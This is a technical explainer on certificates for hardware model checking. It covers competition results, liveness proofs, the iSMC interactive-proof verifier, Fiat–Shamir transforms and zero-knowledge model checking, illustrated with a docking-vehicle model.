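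Froleyks and colleagues also compared ric3 with abc, the 2020 winner, which could not enter in 2024 because it doesn't write certificates. On the 2020 benchmarks, ric3 solved 36 more than abc and was faster on 247 of the 256 that both solved. When a benchmark counted only if the certificate check also finished within the hour, ric3 lost one benchmark from each year's set. Because the comparison is between a 2024 program and a 2020 one, it can't isolate the effect of certification on performance. Better evidence of that effect is that producing certificates made no measurable difference to ric3's speed.

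The witness circuits were compact, with a geometric mean size, measured in inputs, latches and AND gates, of 1.74 times that of the model. More than 80% were less than twice as large as the model. Pavy's witnesses averaged 1.22 times the model's size, and those of another tool, supercar, averaged 2.62 times. These averages cover only the benchmarks that a tool solved within an hour. A model whose smallest witness is astronomically large would have been excluded as unsolved, so the averages are not evidence against the worst-case limit.

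The largest witness, which supercar produced for a large counter, had over 7 million gates, while the model had fewer than 2,000. Certifaiger still checked it within 900 seconds, about 30% less time than the model checking had taken. Two of pavy's witnesses were among the hardest to check, though they were 20% smaller than their models. Overall, size was only weakly correlated with checking time.

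In six cases, model checking and validation together exceeded the one-hour limit by more than 5%. For five of these benchmarks, another tool had found a witness that Certifaiger could check in under 100 seconds, so the difficulty came from the particular witness rather than the model. Only ric3 solved the sixth, so there is no other tool's witness to compare.

### Invalid certificates

Of the 1,536 certificates from the 2024 competition, 44 were invalid, 23 of them traces and 21 witness circuits. Supercar produced 20 of the invalid traces. Eight of these claimed to be counterexamples for benchmarks that other model checkers had proved safe, so those verdicts were almost certainly wrong. Without certificates, the competition could still have noticed these disagreements, but only because several tools had tried the same benchmarks. An auditor with one model checker and one controller cannot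 make that comparison. An invalid witness circuit, like the wrong rank for d2, does not by itself mean that the verdict is wrong.

The competition would have produced many more invalid certificates if the organisers had not fuzzed the model checkers with generated circuits beforehand. At first, every model checker produced invalid certificates. The organisers reduced the failing circuits to minimal examples and sent them to the developers, and most tools eventually passed thousands of generated tests. Many of the 44 invalid certificates in the competition came from bugs that the fuzzing had already exposed. The developers reported that writing a correct model checker took far more effort than adding certificates to it.

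### Short certificates, hard checks

Each of the five conditions is an implication between circuits. To test one, Certifaiger passes its negation to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. If no such values exist, the condition holds. The reset, property and base checks are usually trivial. The transition and step checks involve the circuit's behaviour from one step to the next and account for most of the difficulty.

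Seufert and Scholl (2026) note in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* that deciding whether a given invariant is inductive is coNP-complete, whereas comparing two circuits with memory is PSPACE-complete in general. A witness circuit therefore makes the problem easier. But SAT solving is hard in the worst case, so a witness circuit, unlike the docking vehicle's rank table, is not guaranteed to be quick to check, and the checker may need time exponential in the size of the circuit.

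The claim that a tool produces "polynomial certificates" can therefore mean that the certificates have polynomial length or that they can be checked in polynomial time. Witness circuits are smaller partly because they leave more work to the checker. Even so, short witnesses are still unlikely to exist for every safe model, because they would make PSPACE equal to a class only one level above NP and coNP.

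The hard cases occur in practice. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025), in *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking*, submitted 20 of these checks as test problems for a SAT competition. In one case, ric3 took 0.64 seconds to check the model, but MiniSat, an older SAT solver, could not finish the transition check in ten hours. MiniSat failed to finish 11 of the 20 checks within that time. These problems are not a random sample, and Kissat, the solver inside Certifaiger, checked all 1,492 valid certificates from the 2024 competition within the same limit. Fast certification in that competition therefore depends on a modern SAT solver, which is itself a complicated program. An auditor could require a proof from the solver for each check, as SAT competitions do, but the proof may not be short.

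Developers have started to design model checkers with certificate checking in mind. Ferdowsi and Kovacs (2026), in *Certificate-Aware Property-Directed Reachability*, observe that most implementations of property-directed reachability, also called IC3, aim only for a quick answer. Users also need certificates that are compact and take little computation to check, so their version uses a ranking learned beforehand from other circuits to decide which of the algorithm's proposals to try first. Seufert and Scholl produce certificates for proofs that use retiming, a step in which chip designers often move memory elements across logic gates to save time or space. To their knowledge, no earlier certificate had covered retiming as a preprocessing step. Their tool retimes the circuits before the proof and then converts the certificate back into one for the original problem.

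### What the 2025 rules required

The 2025 competition brought back a liveness track, which had last run in 2017. In the competition's vocabulary, a property is "satisfiable" if it fails, meaning that a counterexample exists. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) report in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* that certificates were compulsory for satisfiable liveness properties and optional for unsatisfiable ones. A tool therefore had to certify a verdict that a vehicle could avoid docking forever, but not a verdict that it would always dock. The HWMCC (2025) rules page lists the requirements for the other tracks, two of which use word-level models, with whole binary numbers instead of single bits.

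| Track | Property fails | Property holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | trace required | witness circuit required |
| Bit-level liveness | trace required | certificate optional |
| Word-level safety (two tracks) | trace required | no certificate required |

Only one of the four tracks therefore required evidence for a "holds" verdict. The results appear in the organisers' slides, Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*. On the 264 liveness benchmarks, the winner, nuXmv, found 107 failures and gave 113 "holds" verdicts, and all 220 answers counted. The organisers also ran super-prove, a version of abc, outside the ranking. They rejected all 86 of its reported failures because it supplied no traces, but accepted its 96 "holds" verdicts. The organisers checked 992 bit-level certificates for "holds" verdicts, all from the safety track.

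Nine of these 992 witness circuits (just under 1%) were invalid, compared with 21 of 1,083 the year before. Checking every bit-level trace and certificate took 33 hours on two processor cores at a time, while solving took 900 hours on sixteen. The solving time includes many attempts that ended without an answer, so this ratio exaggerates the checker's speed more than the 34% for ric3 does.

These appear to be the latest rules and results. The slides give no definite year for the next edition, but they list plans to add a word-level liveness track and to require certificates for word-level "holds" verdicts. The competition ran alongside the FMCAD conference in 2024 and 2025, but the contents of Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, include no competition report. The organisers may have skipped the year, as they did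 from 2021 to 2023.

### Proofs that something eventually happens

Certification for liveness lags behind certification for safety because the witness format certifies only an invariant, and an invariant does not prove progress. In 2025 Froleyks and colleagues still described certificates for liveness algorithms as an open research problem. Developers have tried several workarounds, which are easiest to follow using the example of a vehicle that stays docked once it docks.

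A standard translation turns liveness into safety. The modeller adds an input called save, which can switch on at any step and store a copy of the current state. If the vehicle later returns to the stored state without having docked, it can repeat the loop forever. "The vehicle never returns to the stored state without having docked" is a safety property, so any safety checker can check it. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) uses this translation because many hardware model checkers still do not support liveness directly. The translation adds a second copy of every latch and one latch to record whether a state has been saved, so the 42-latch controller model would grow to 85 latches.

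Kuismin and Heljanko (2013) used a variant of this translation to obtain certificates in *Increasing Confidence in Liveness Model Checking Results with Proofs*. The resulting proof is about the translated circuit, as Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta point out in *Certifying rlive*, so the auditor has to trust the translation.

Another algorithm, k-liveness, tries to prove that the vehicle is undocked in at most k states of any run, first for k = 0, then for k = 1, and so on. Each attempt is a safety check. For the docking vehicle it succeeds at k = 4, because the longest route passes through d4, d3, d2 and d1. In a finite model such a bound exists whenever the liveness property is true. Griggio, Roveri and Tonetta (2021) showed how to turn a successful k-liveness check into a deductive proof with negligible extra work for the model checker, and extended the method to all of LTL. But no theorem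 prover checked those proofs.

*Avoiding the Shoals* (Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) introduces a newer algorithm, rlive. It looks for a run that stays undocked forever by moving from one undocked state to the next. If it meets a state already on its current path, it has found a loop, and the property fails. If it can go no further, the safety checker supplies an invariant that describes the dead end. This set of states is called a shoal, and rlive excludes it from the rest of the search.

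On the docking vehicle, the search runs from d4 through d3 and d2 to d1 and gets stuck, since d1 leads only to dock. If each invariant is as small as possible, the first shoal contains just dock. As the search backs up, it adds d1, then d2, then d3. Every route from d4 now leads into a shoal, so the property holds. The states join the shoals in order of their ranks in the certificate for AF dock, and each step from an undocked state in a shoal leads to an earlier shoal, just as it leads to a lower rank. In a large model, one circuit describes a whole shoal, so there is no need to write down a rank for each state.

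Sindoni and colleagues turned this argument into a general rule and proved it once in the proof assistant PVS. The model checker, nuXmv, outputs the shoals and one final invariant. A short script translates them, and PVS checks that they satisfy the rule's premises for the particular model. The resulting proof is about the original circuit and relies on PVS, the Yices solver that PVS calls, and the script, but not on rlive having worked correctly.

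They tested the method on 53 competition problems that nuXmv had solved within 20 minutes. With an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory for each, PVS completed 41 proofs and ran out of memory on the other 12. In almost every case, checking the proof took longer than finding the verdict. When there are many shoals, PVS spends much of its time expanding the definitions of "and" and "or" in long formulas. Its SAT solving was usually not the main cause of the delay. A different proof checker might remove most of this overhead, so we can't infer much from these measurements about the time and memory that the rule itself requires. The method currently handles only one fairness condition at a time, which would matter for a model that has to exclude several kinds of unrealistic run, such as an endless headwind and an endless sensor fault.

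*A Theorem Prover Based Approach for SAT-Based Model Checking Certification*, by Sindoni, Pasini and colleagues, describes an earlier pipeline for safety verdicts that involves a similar trade-off. Developers of the model checker don't have to construct witness circuits, but the team concedes that witness circuits are more efficient to check. A liveness format closer to the competition's own may follow, since CAV's 2026 *Accepted Papers* list includes *Liveness Proofs for Hardware Model Checking* by Froleyks, Yu, Bogaerts, Biere and Heljanko.

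### Formulas about some path

Witness circuits and the proofs from k-liveness and rlive all concern what happens on every run. None of them covers EF restart or AG EF restart, and the competition has no track for such formulas.

Witness circuits would need more than a small extension to support a claim that some run exists in the model. The simulation goes in the wrong direction for this, because the witness, like an over-approximation, can have runs that the model lacks. For example, the one-latch witness for the shifting circuit places no restriction on the other three bits, so it is compatible with a run that reaches 1010, a state the real circuit never reaches.

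A certificate for AG EF restart on a circuit could instead use an invariant, ranks and chosen successors, as for the docking vehicle. All three would be written as circuits over the model's own latches, with each successor determined by a choice of inputs. Checking the certificate would again be a SAT problem. Without the choice of inputs, the checker would have to decide for every state whether suitable inputs exist, and problems that combine "for all" and "there exists" in this way are generally harder than SAT.

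## iSMC: checking a CTL verdict by questioning the prover

A certificate checker reads a fixed document, and for some models every suitable document is probably too long to read. iSMC, a model checker from May 2026, replaces the document with a dialogue between two modules, a prover and a verifier. A third module, the solver, first computes a verdict with BDDs. The verifier then questions the prover about that computation and accepts or rejects the verdict. Czerner and colleagues present iSMC as the first model checker to work this way.

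iSMC accepts any CTL formula, including AG EF restart, for which witness circuits offer no evidence. It also accepts justice requirements, conditions that a path has to meet infinitely often in order to count, which can exclude unrealistic runs such as an endless headwind.

The design suits a client with a small computer that checks results from a server it does not trust. For a neural controller, the developer might run the solver and the prover on a large machine while an auditor runs the verifier on a laptop.

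### Trusting a computation without repeating it

iSMC belongs to a line of work on how to trust a result computed by someone else's machine, which Walfish and Blumberg survey in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. They open with an image from 1991 of one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable software, and explain that a fully general solution exists in theory. iSMC handles only computations made of BDD operations, which keeps its overhead much lower than that of the general methods.

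The theory rests on interactive proofs, and Czerner and colleagues give a simple example. A prover claims that two graphs differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and asks which graph the result came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the claim is true, but can only guess if it is false, because the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

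The complexity class IP contains every problem that has a dialogue of this kind with a polynomial-time verifier. The verifier must always accept a true claim if the prover answers truthfully, and it may accept a false claim only with exponentially small probability, whatever the prover answers. These are exactly the problems in PSPACE, by Shamir's theorem (IP = PSPACE). CTL model checking on circuits and programs is one of them, so a polynomial-time verifier exists even for verdicts that probably have no short certificate. Interaction helps only because the verifier's questions are random. If the prover could predict them all, it could write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary certificate.

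For decades the theorem had little effect on verification tools, because the prover in the standard dialogue works through a complete truth table. Couillard and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prover can compute its answers from BDDs instead. Their tool, blic, solves quantified Boolean formulas, which contain "for all" and "there exists". On the largest formulas in a family based on a domino game, the prover and verifier exchanged about 132 MiB of data, and the verifier needed one second. PGBDDQ, a solver that writes conventional proofs, produced about 7,465 MiB, and its checker ran for roughly an hour and a half. PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and use a text format, which explains only part of the gap.

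### What the prover sends first

After the solver finishes, the prover sends the verifier a trace, which lists the operations that the solver performed and an assertion for each decision it made along the way. For AG EF d4 on the six-state docking vehicle, a simplified trace looks like this:

| Operation | Assertion |
|---|---|
| C1 = d4 | |
| C2 = d4 ∪ Pre(C1) | C2 ≠ C1 |
| C3 = d4 ∪ Pre(C2) | C3 ≠ C2 |
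| C4 = d4 ∪ Pre(C3) | C4 ≠ C3 |
| C5 = d4 ∪ Pre(C4) | C5 = C4 |
| D1 = all states outside C5 | |
| D2 = D1 ∪ Pre(D1) | D2 = D1 |
| B = D2 ∩ initial states | B is empty |

The solver stopped looking for states that can return to d4 because C5 = C4. D1 contains the stranded states, and the last assertion is the verdict.

The verifier receives these lines but none of the sets. Each operation takes one line, even if it combines two BDDs with millions of nodes. In a real trace, Pre is split into smaller steps, which include renaming the set's variables to their "after" versions and later removing these one by one. Removing a variable means joining two results with OR, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. The trace therefore describes a large circuit whose gates are BDD operations and whose inputs are the model's formulas for its initial states, transitions and labels.

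### Sets of states as polynomials

The verifier has to find out whether C5 and C4 are equal without seeing either. To make this possible, the protocol turns every Boolean function in the circuit into a polynomial. NOT f becomes 1 − f, f AND g becomes f·g, and f OR g becomes f + g − f·g. The polynomial has the same value as the function when every variable is 0 or 1, but it can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, the polynomial for x OR y is x + y − xy, which equals −7 when x is 3 and y is 5. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so the numbers form a finite field with p elements. Czerner and colleagues used p = 2⁶¹ − 1, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

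A value such as −7 does not correspond to any state of the vehicle, but these extra points make small differences between sets easy to detect. Suppose two sets of 42-bit states are identical except that one also contains the state in which every bit is 1. The polynomials for the two sets then differ by x₁·x₂·…·x₄₂, which is 0 on every state except that one, so a verifier that compared the sets on random states would need trillions of attempts to find the difference. At a random point of the field, however, this product is 0 only if one of the 42 random numbers is 0. The chance of that is about 42 in 2.3 × 10¹⁸, so one question is practically certain to expose the difference.

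This works for any two different polynomials of low degree. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables, where two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/p.

Without further measures, a chain of AND gates can double the degree at every step, because multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees. Equal functions could also get different polynomials. For example, "x AND x" becomes x², although it is the same function as x.

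Degree reduction solves both problems by replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself. For instance, x³y + 3x² becomes xy + 3x. This doesn't change the polynomial's value when every variable is 0 or 1, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The protocol reduces the degree in every variable after every AND, OR or similar gate, so no exponent rises above 2. After reduction, two functions are equal exactly when their polynomials are.

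### From the assertions down to the variables

The prover and verifier first reduce each assertion to claims about single values. For C5 = C4, the verifier picks a random field element for every variable and asks the prover for the values of both polynomials at that point. If the two values differ, the verifier rejects. Otherwise, it still has to check two claims of the form "this polynomial has the value k at this point". For an assertion such as C3 ≠ C2, the prover first names a point where the two polynomials differ, for example a state that belongs to only one of the sets.

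The verifier then works through the circuit from the outputs towards the inputs. In each round, it replaces a claim about one gate with claims about the gates that feed into it. At an AND gate, it asks the prover for the values of the two inputs at the same point, multiplies them, and compares the product with the claimed value. If the product matches but the original claim was false, at least one of the two new claims must be false. Gates that set a variable to 0 or 1, or rename a variable, need no questions because the verifier only has to adjust the point.

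To check a degree reduction in x, the verifier asks the prover for the unreduced polynomial with every variable except x fixed at its current value. The prover sends the three coefficients of a polynomial q(x) of degree at most 2. If the current value of x is s, the verifier checks that s·q(1) + (1 − s)·q(0) equals the claimed value of the reduced polynomial. It then draws a new random value r for x and continues with the claim that the unreduced polynomial has the value q(r) there. If the earlier claim was false, q must be wrong to pass the check. A wrong q agrees with the correct polynomial at no more than two points, so the new claim is also false unless r is one of them.

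The solver often uses the same set several times. C2, for example, appears in two assertions and in the computation of C3, so the verifier may end up with several claims about it at different points. If the verifier handled each claim separately, the number of claims could double repeatedly as it worked back through the computation. It therefore merges them, one variable at a time. It asks the prover for each claim's polynomial in that variable, checks the polynomial against the claim, and then sets the variable to the same random value in every claim. Once all the claims refer to the same point, they must all give the same value.

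At the bottom of the circuit, each remaining claim concerns a constant or a single variable, so the verifier can check it without the prover's help. An example is the claim that the polynomial x has the value 17 at the point where x is 17.

A false assertion can go undetected only if some random number turns a false claim into a true one. For a circuit with N operations and n variables, the probability of this is at most (4nN + n)/p, where merging and the degree reductions each contribute 2nN/p and the equality assertions contribute n/p. The 42-bit controller model has 84 variables, counting the "before" and "after" copies, so with 200,000 operations the bound is about 3 in 100 billion. A larger prime or a second run reduces it. The verifier never rejects a true trace if the prover answers correctly, but a faulty prover can cause a rejection even when the verdict is right.

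### A false claim about "x and x"

Czerner and colleagues illustrate the protocol using a circuit with one AND gate, whose inputs are both x, and one degree reduction. The function is true only when x is 1. Suppose the prover claims that it is true for both values of x.

The verifier can test a count by evaluating the reduced polynomial once, with every variable set to 1/2 (the field element that gives 1 when doubled). The result equals the fraction of assignments that make the function true. The reduced polynomial here is x, so the correct value is 1/2, but the false claim implies a value of 1.

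The verifier asks for the polynomial as it was before the reduction. The correct answer is x², but with it the check gives ½(1 + 0) = 1/2 instead of 1, so the verifier rejects. To pass the check, the prover has to send another polynomial q of degree at most 2 with q(0) + q(1) = 2, such as the constant polynomial q(x) = 1.

The verifier now draws a random number r and asks for the value of x at r. It checks that the square of the answer equals q(r), and then that the answer equals r. Both checks succeed only if q(r) = r². For the constant polynomial this requires r² = 1, so r must be 1 or −1. For every other choice of q, at most two values of r pass both checks, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2 in 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

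The order of the questions is essential. If the prover already knows that r will be 5, it can send q(x) = (3x² + 5x)/4. Then q(0) + q(1) = 0 + 2 and q(5) = 25, so every check succeeds and the verifier accepts a false claim. (For a general r other than 1, the polynomial is ((r − 2)x² + rx)/(r − 1). The paper has r in the denominator, which is a slip.)

### How the prover finds the answers

The prover can evaluate a reduced polynomial directly from a BDD. If a node tests x and its branches have values a (for x = 0) and b (for x = 1), the node's value is (1 − x)·a + x·b. This is the value of one branch when x is 0 or 1, and a linear combination of both values for any other x. The prover therefore visits each node once.

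Ordinary BDDs cannot represent the polynomials between an AND gate and its last degree reduction. Couillard and colleagues found that the standard algorithm for combining two BDDs passes through intermediate stages that correspond exactly to these polynomials. If the solver keeps these stages, the prover only has to evaluate them.

Their protocol was still poorly suited to model checking. It treated renaming and equality tests as computationally heavy, though both are common in traces. Their BDD library also could not use a global cache of earlier results, and such a cache speeds up model checking by one or two orders of magnitude. iSMC's protocol, TraceCert, needs almost no computation for equality tests and little for renaming, and its library, clic, restores the cache. Together with a variant that uses less memory, these changes made iSMC 2.26 times faster on average than a version built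 on the older protocol and library, and up to 73 times faster on individual benchmarks. Memory use fell by a factor of 16 on average.

### The experiment with 53 benchmarks

Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on benchmarks from the 2025 hardware competition's liveness track. The prover had a 15-minute limit. The verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds and was on average 33.4 times faster than the prover. The probability of accepting a false assertion never exceeded 2.54 in 10 million. The prover took about twice as long to solve and answer questions as it took to solve alone.

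The solver itself was 5.84 times slower on average than NuSMV, an established BDD-based model checker that does not certify its answers. The main reason is that NuSMV conjoins a set with the transition function and removes variables in a single step, called a relational product. Nobody yet knows how to certify this step directly in a dialogue, so iSMC performs it piece by piece. Very roughly, a user waits a dozen times as long for a certified answer from iSMC as for an uncertified one from NuSMV.

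These figures cover only the 53 benchmarks that iSMC finished within 15 minutes, while the track had 264, according to Preiner and colleagues. The averages therefore leave out any benchmark that NuSMV could solve and iSMC could not, as well as any on which iSMC ran out of memory. In the competition, nuXmv solved 220 of the 264 on the same type of processor, but it had an hour instead of 15 minutes and four times as much memory. The difference between 53 and 220 therefore doesn't reflect the two methods alone, but iSMC could not finish most of the track under the test conditions.

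The selection also leaves most of CTL untested. Each benchmark in the track has a single justice property, and checking it amounts to deciding whether some run can meet a condition infinitely often. The set contains no nested requirements like AG EF restart, although support for such formulas is iSMC's main advantage over the competition's certificates. The protocol handles them in the same way, since it works only with BDD operations, so there is no particular reason to expect problems, but nobody has published timings for them. The benchmarks are also hardware circuits, and a finite-state model of a neural controller could produce BDDs of a very different size.

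### Polynomial in the length of the trace

According to Czerner and colleagues, the verifier's running time is proportional to n²ℓ, where n is the number of variables and ℓ is the length of the trace. This is polynomial in n and ℓ, but not always in the size of the model, because the trace can be exponentially longer than the model.

The length depends mainly on how many rounds the fixpoint computations need. To find the states that can reach a goal, the solver needs about as many rounds as there are steps from the farthest such state to the goal by the shortest route. For a 42-bit counter that has to reach its highest value, the verifier would have to read more than four trillion lines. The BDDs stay tiny in this example, so the prover would hardly be slower than the verifier. The experiments showed a milder form of this effect, with the verifier taking almost as long as the prover on some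 benchmarks with long traces and small BDDs.

For many controllers the trace should be manageable. If the docking vehicle can always reach its goal within a few hundred steps, a few hundred rounds are enough for that goal, however many cells the model has. A clock or a fuel gauge that counts down in small units could make the routes much longer. Czerner and colleagues claim polynomial time in the number of variables only for models whose shortest routes all stay within a fixed length and for requirements that look a bounded number of steps ahead. Ordinary certificates cannot achieve even this unless NP = coNP.

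A different algorithm, iterative squaring, keeps the trace short for every model. It starts with a relation that connects each state to itself and its successors. The solver repeatedly combines this relation with itself to get all pairs of states that are at most two steps apart, then four, then eight. After 42 rounds, the relation covers up to 2⁴² steps, the number of states in a 42-bit model. The trace length and the verifier's work are therefore always polynomial, as IP = PSPACE guarantees.

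Iterative squaring requires the solver to represent pairs of states at every distance, whereas the usual method represents only one set of states at a time, and the BDDs can become enormous. Czerner and colleagues acknowledge that iterative squaring is known to be much less efficient and give no measurements for it. With the usual method, a difficult model can produce a trace that is too long for the verifier, while with squaring the solver is more likely never to finish.

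### A prover that forgets

TraceCert starts at the end of the trace, whereas the solver starts at the beginning, so the prover has to keep every BDD until the solver has finished, which can fill the memory. The variant TraceCertRev uses less memory because it asks its questions in the solver's order, which lets the prover delete each BDD after answering the questions about it.

To make this possible, the verifier draws one random value for each variable at the start and uses the same values throughout. In the example of "x and x", the prover now receives r before it sends q(x), so a prover that remembers r can send the fake polynomial. The proof that TraceCertRev is reliable assumes that the prover's answers do not depend on earlier questions. Under this assumption, the error bound is the same as for TraceCert.

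Czerner and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable if the prover may be faulty but is not malicious. An ordinary bug is unlikely to produce a polynomial that fits a number from an earlier question. They add that if the prover's code is public, program analysis can confirm that it stores nothing between questions. But an auditor would also need to know that the server is running that code, and a developer who wants a controller approved has a motive to run different code.

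*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes ResCertify, a dialogue about proofs that a Boolean formula is unsatisfiable. ResCertify also relies on a prover that does not remember earlier questions, or on two provers that cannot communicate. Czerner and colleagues state more bluntly that a verifier can check neither condition, so such protocols provide safety (protection against accidents) but not security (protection against an adversary).

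It therefore matters which variant produced iSMC's results. The variant is identified as TraceCertRev in the comparison with the older protocol, but it is not stated for the verifier's speed or the error probability. The older protocol solved four fewer benchmarks than TraceCertRev, and the benchmark set consists of everything iSMC could finish, so TraceCertRev was probably the standard configuration throughout. If so, the bound of 2.54 in 10 million does not apply to a dishonest prover. An auditor who suspects dishonesty needs TraceCert, which will probably use more memory and may fail on some models that TraceCertRev can handle.

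### Is it the right trace?

If any assertion in the trace is false, the verifier almost certainly rejects. This does not guarantee that the trace records the right algorithm or that the algorithm ran on the right model.

Suppose the vehicle is trapped between two cells, and a buggy solver starts its computation for EF restart from these cells instead of the empty set. It soon stops at a fixpoint that still contains both cells and is not the smallest. Every assertion in its trace is true, including the last one, that no initial state lies outside the set. The verifier therefore accepts the trace, but the verdict that EF restart holds is false. The verifier also accepts a trace that starts from the wrong transition function.

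Before the dialogue starts, the auditor's software should therefore build the formulas for the initial states, transitions and labels from the auditor's own copy of the model, and confirm that the trace uses the operations the CTL algorithm prescribes for the CTL formula being checked. It could even write most of the trace itself, because for a given CTL formula only the number of rounds in each fixpoint computation depends on the run. For AG EF d4, the prover would only have to supply two round counts, and the verifier could fill in the rest, including the assertions.

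The related tools come close to this. blic derives its circuit directly from the input formula, so a user has to trust only the verifier. The code for that protocol is about 400 lines long, far shorter than the SAT solver used in a witness-circuit check. ResCertify's verifier receives the length of the proof and builds its circuit from that length and the formula.

### Convincing someone who was not there

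Anybody can check a saved rank table or witness circuit years later, but a record of a dialogue is much weaker evidence. Anyone who knows in advance that r will be 5 can produce a record about "x and x" in which every check succeeds. The auditor who ran the verifier knows that it drew r at random after receiving q(x). A regulator who receives the auditor's log must either trust that it did or repeat the dialogue, which requires the prover to still be available.

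The standard remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which iSMC does not include. The prover computes each "random" number itself by hashing everything sent so far. In the example, r would be the hash of the circuit, the claim and q(x), so a prover that changed q to suit r would get a different r. The prover can then write out the dialogue alone, and any reader can recompute the hashes and repeat the checks.

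This requires a verifier that keeps no secrets. TraceCert qualifies because each random number becomes known as soon as the verifier uses it. The dialogue about the two graphs does not, because the verifier has to hide which graph it picked. TraceCertRev is also unsuitable. Its random numbers must exist before the prover has sent the polynomials they test, so they cannot be hashes of those polynomials. In addition, a prover that computes the numbers itself cannot be assumed to have forgotten them.

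Even with TraceCert, an error probability that is acceptable in a live dialogue may be too high for a written one, because a prover working alone can discard failed attempts and try again, whereas an auditor would catch the first failure. If the bound of 2.54 in 10 million were tight, about four million attempts would be enough for a false proof to pass, so a written version would need a much larger prime. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) addresses this problem for another protocol by analysing a prover that can return to an earlier point in the dialogue and continue differently.

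The hash must also cover the full public statement and all the prover's earlier messages, according to *VRMaaS* (2026), which applies the transform to a service that scores the outputs of language models. If anything is missing from the hash input, a dishonest prover can choose it after seeing the challenge. For iSMC, the statement would consist of the model, the formula, the trace and the prime.

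*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) notes that the transform is sound if the hash function behaves like a truly random function. For real hash functions, researchers had found failures only in protocols designed to fail, until this paper presented an attack on a standard and popular one. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarises the result as showing that for every hash function there is a circuit, built for that function, for which the written version of the protocol accepts a false statement.

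The attacked protocol, like TraceCert, works through a circuit layer by layer. The attack does not directly apply to TraceCert, but it depends on the attacker's freedom to choose the circuit, and in iSMC the circuit comes from a trace that the prover supplies. If the auditor's software writes the trace instead, the prover loses most of that freedom, but a developer who supplies the model still chooses part of the circuit.

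## Zero-knowledge model checking: auditing a system the auditor may not see

An auditor needs a copy of the model to check a rank table, a witness circuit or an iSMC trace. A developer may refuse to provide one because it would show competitors how the controller behaves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the developer to prove that a secret system satisfies a public temporal specification, and for the auditor to check the proof without seeing the system.

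### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model and a secret random number. The string reveals nothing about the model (it is "hiding"), and the developer cannot find a second model that fits the same string (it is "binding"). To open the commitment later, the developer reveals the model and the random number, and anyone can check them by recomputing the string.

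A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. In the dialogue about the two graphs, for example, a verifier who follows the rules is told only which graph it picked, which it already knows. In zero-knowledge model checking, the developer proves that it knows a model that matches the commitment and that a public certificate is valid for this model. The developer writes the proof once, using the Fiat–Shamir transform to generate any random questions the protocol needs, and any regulator can check the file.

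A dishonest developer has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, provided certain elliptic-curve problems are too hard to solve. TraceCert's error bound requires no such assumption.

### Public ranks, secret transitions

The certificate consists of a ranking function and an automaton that recognises the executions violating the specification. For the requirement that the vehicle eventually docks, the automaton accepts every run that stays undocked forever, and the rank has to fall at each step from an undocked state. The ranks for AF dock in the six-state model do this, from 4 at d4 to 0 at dock. The state crash gets the rank infinity, and the ranks must rule out any way of reaching it from the start. (For more complicated formulas, each pair of a model state and an automaton state has its own rank, which may never rise and must fall on the transitions that the automaton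 marks.)

The specification, the automaton, the ranks and the commitment are public. In the simpler of the two schemes, the list of states and their labels are also public. The developer keeps the initial states and the transitions secret. Every condition on the ranks then has the form "if the model contains this transition, the rank falls", where the first half is secret and the second is public.

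### Proving that forbidden transitions are absent

In the explicit-state scheme, an auditor can list all transitions that would violate the ranks without knowing which transitions the model contains. Six states allow 36 conceivable transitions. From d4, the transitions to d4 itself and to crash are forbidden, because all other states have lower ranks. Three transitions are forbidden from d3, four from d2 and five from d1, for a total of 14. No transitions are forbidden from dock, where the vehicle has already met the requirement, or from crash, which the vehicle must never reach. The developer has to show that the model contains none of the 14 transitions and that crash is not an initial state.

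To do this, the developer assigns a number to each of the 36 pairs of states and builds a polynomial that is 1 at the model's nine transitions and 0 at the other 27 pairs. The commitment is to this polynomial. If e₁ to e₁₄ are the numbers of the forbidden pairs, the polynomial is 0 at all of them exactly when (X − e₁)(X − e₂)…(X − e₁₄) divides it. The developer divides by this product and commits to the quotient. The verifier then checks at a single point whether the quotient times the divisor equals the original polynomial.

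TraceCert relies on the same kind of test, but its verifier draws the point after the prover has answered. Here, a setup procedure fixes the point in advance and publishes it only in an encoded form that both parties can calculate with but not decode. Anyone who knew the point could forge proofs, so Berrang and colleagues assume an honest setup, such as a ceremony in which several participants each contribute a random number and then delete it. An auditor who takes part and deletes their own number does not have to trust the others.

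The finished proof consists of two group elements (points on an elliptic curve, typically a few dozen bytes each), regardless of how many states the model has.

### Farkas' lemma

The symbolic scheme requires a model written as guarded commands rather than as a list of states. Each command pairs a condition with an update, and all conditions and updates must be linear inequalities over whole-number variables. For the docking vehicle, a command might be "if the distance x is at least 1, the new distance x′ is at most x − 1". The coefficients are secret. The ranking function is public and must be linear or piecewise linear.

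Suppose the rank is x. The secret rule contains the inequality x′ − x ≤ −1. A step that failed to lower the rank would satisfy x − x′ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, so no pair of distances satisfies both, and the rank falls whenever the vehicle follows the rule.

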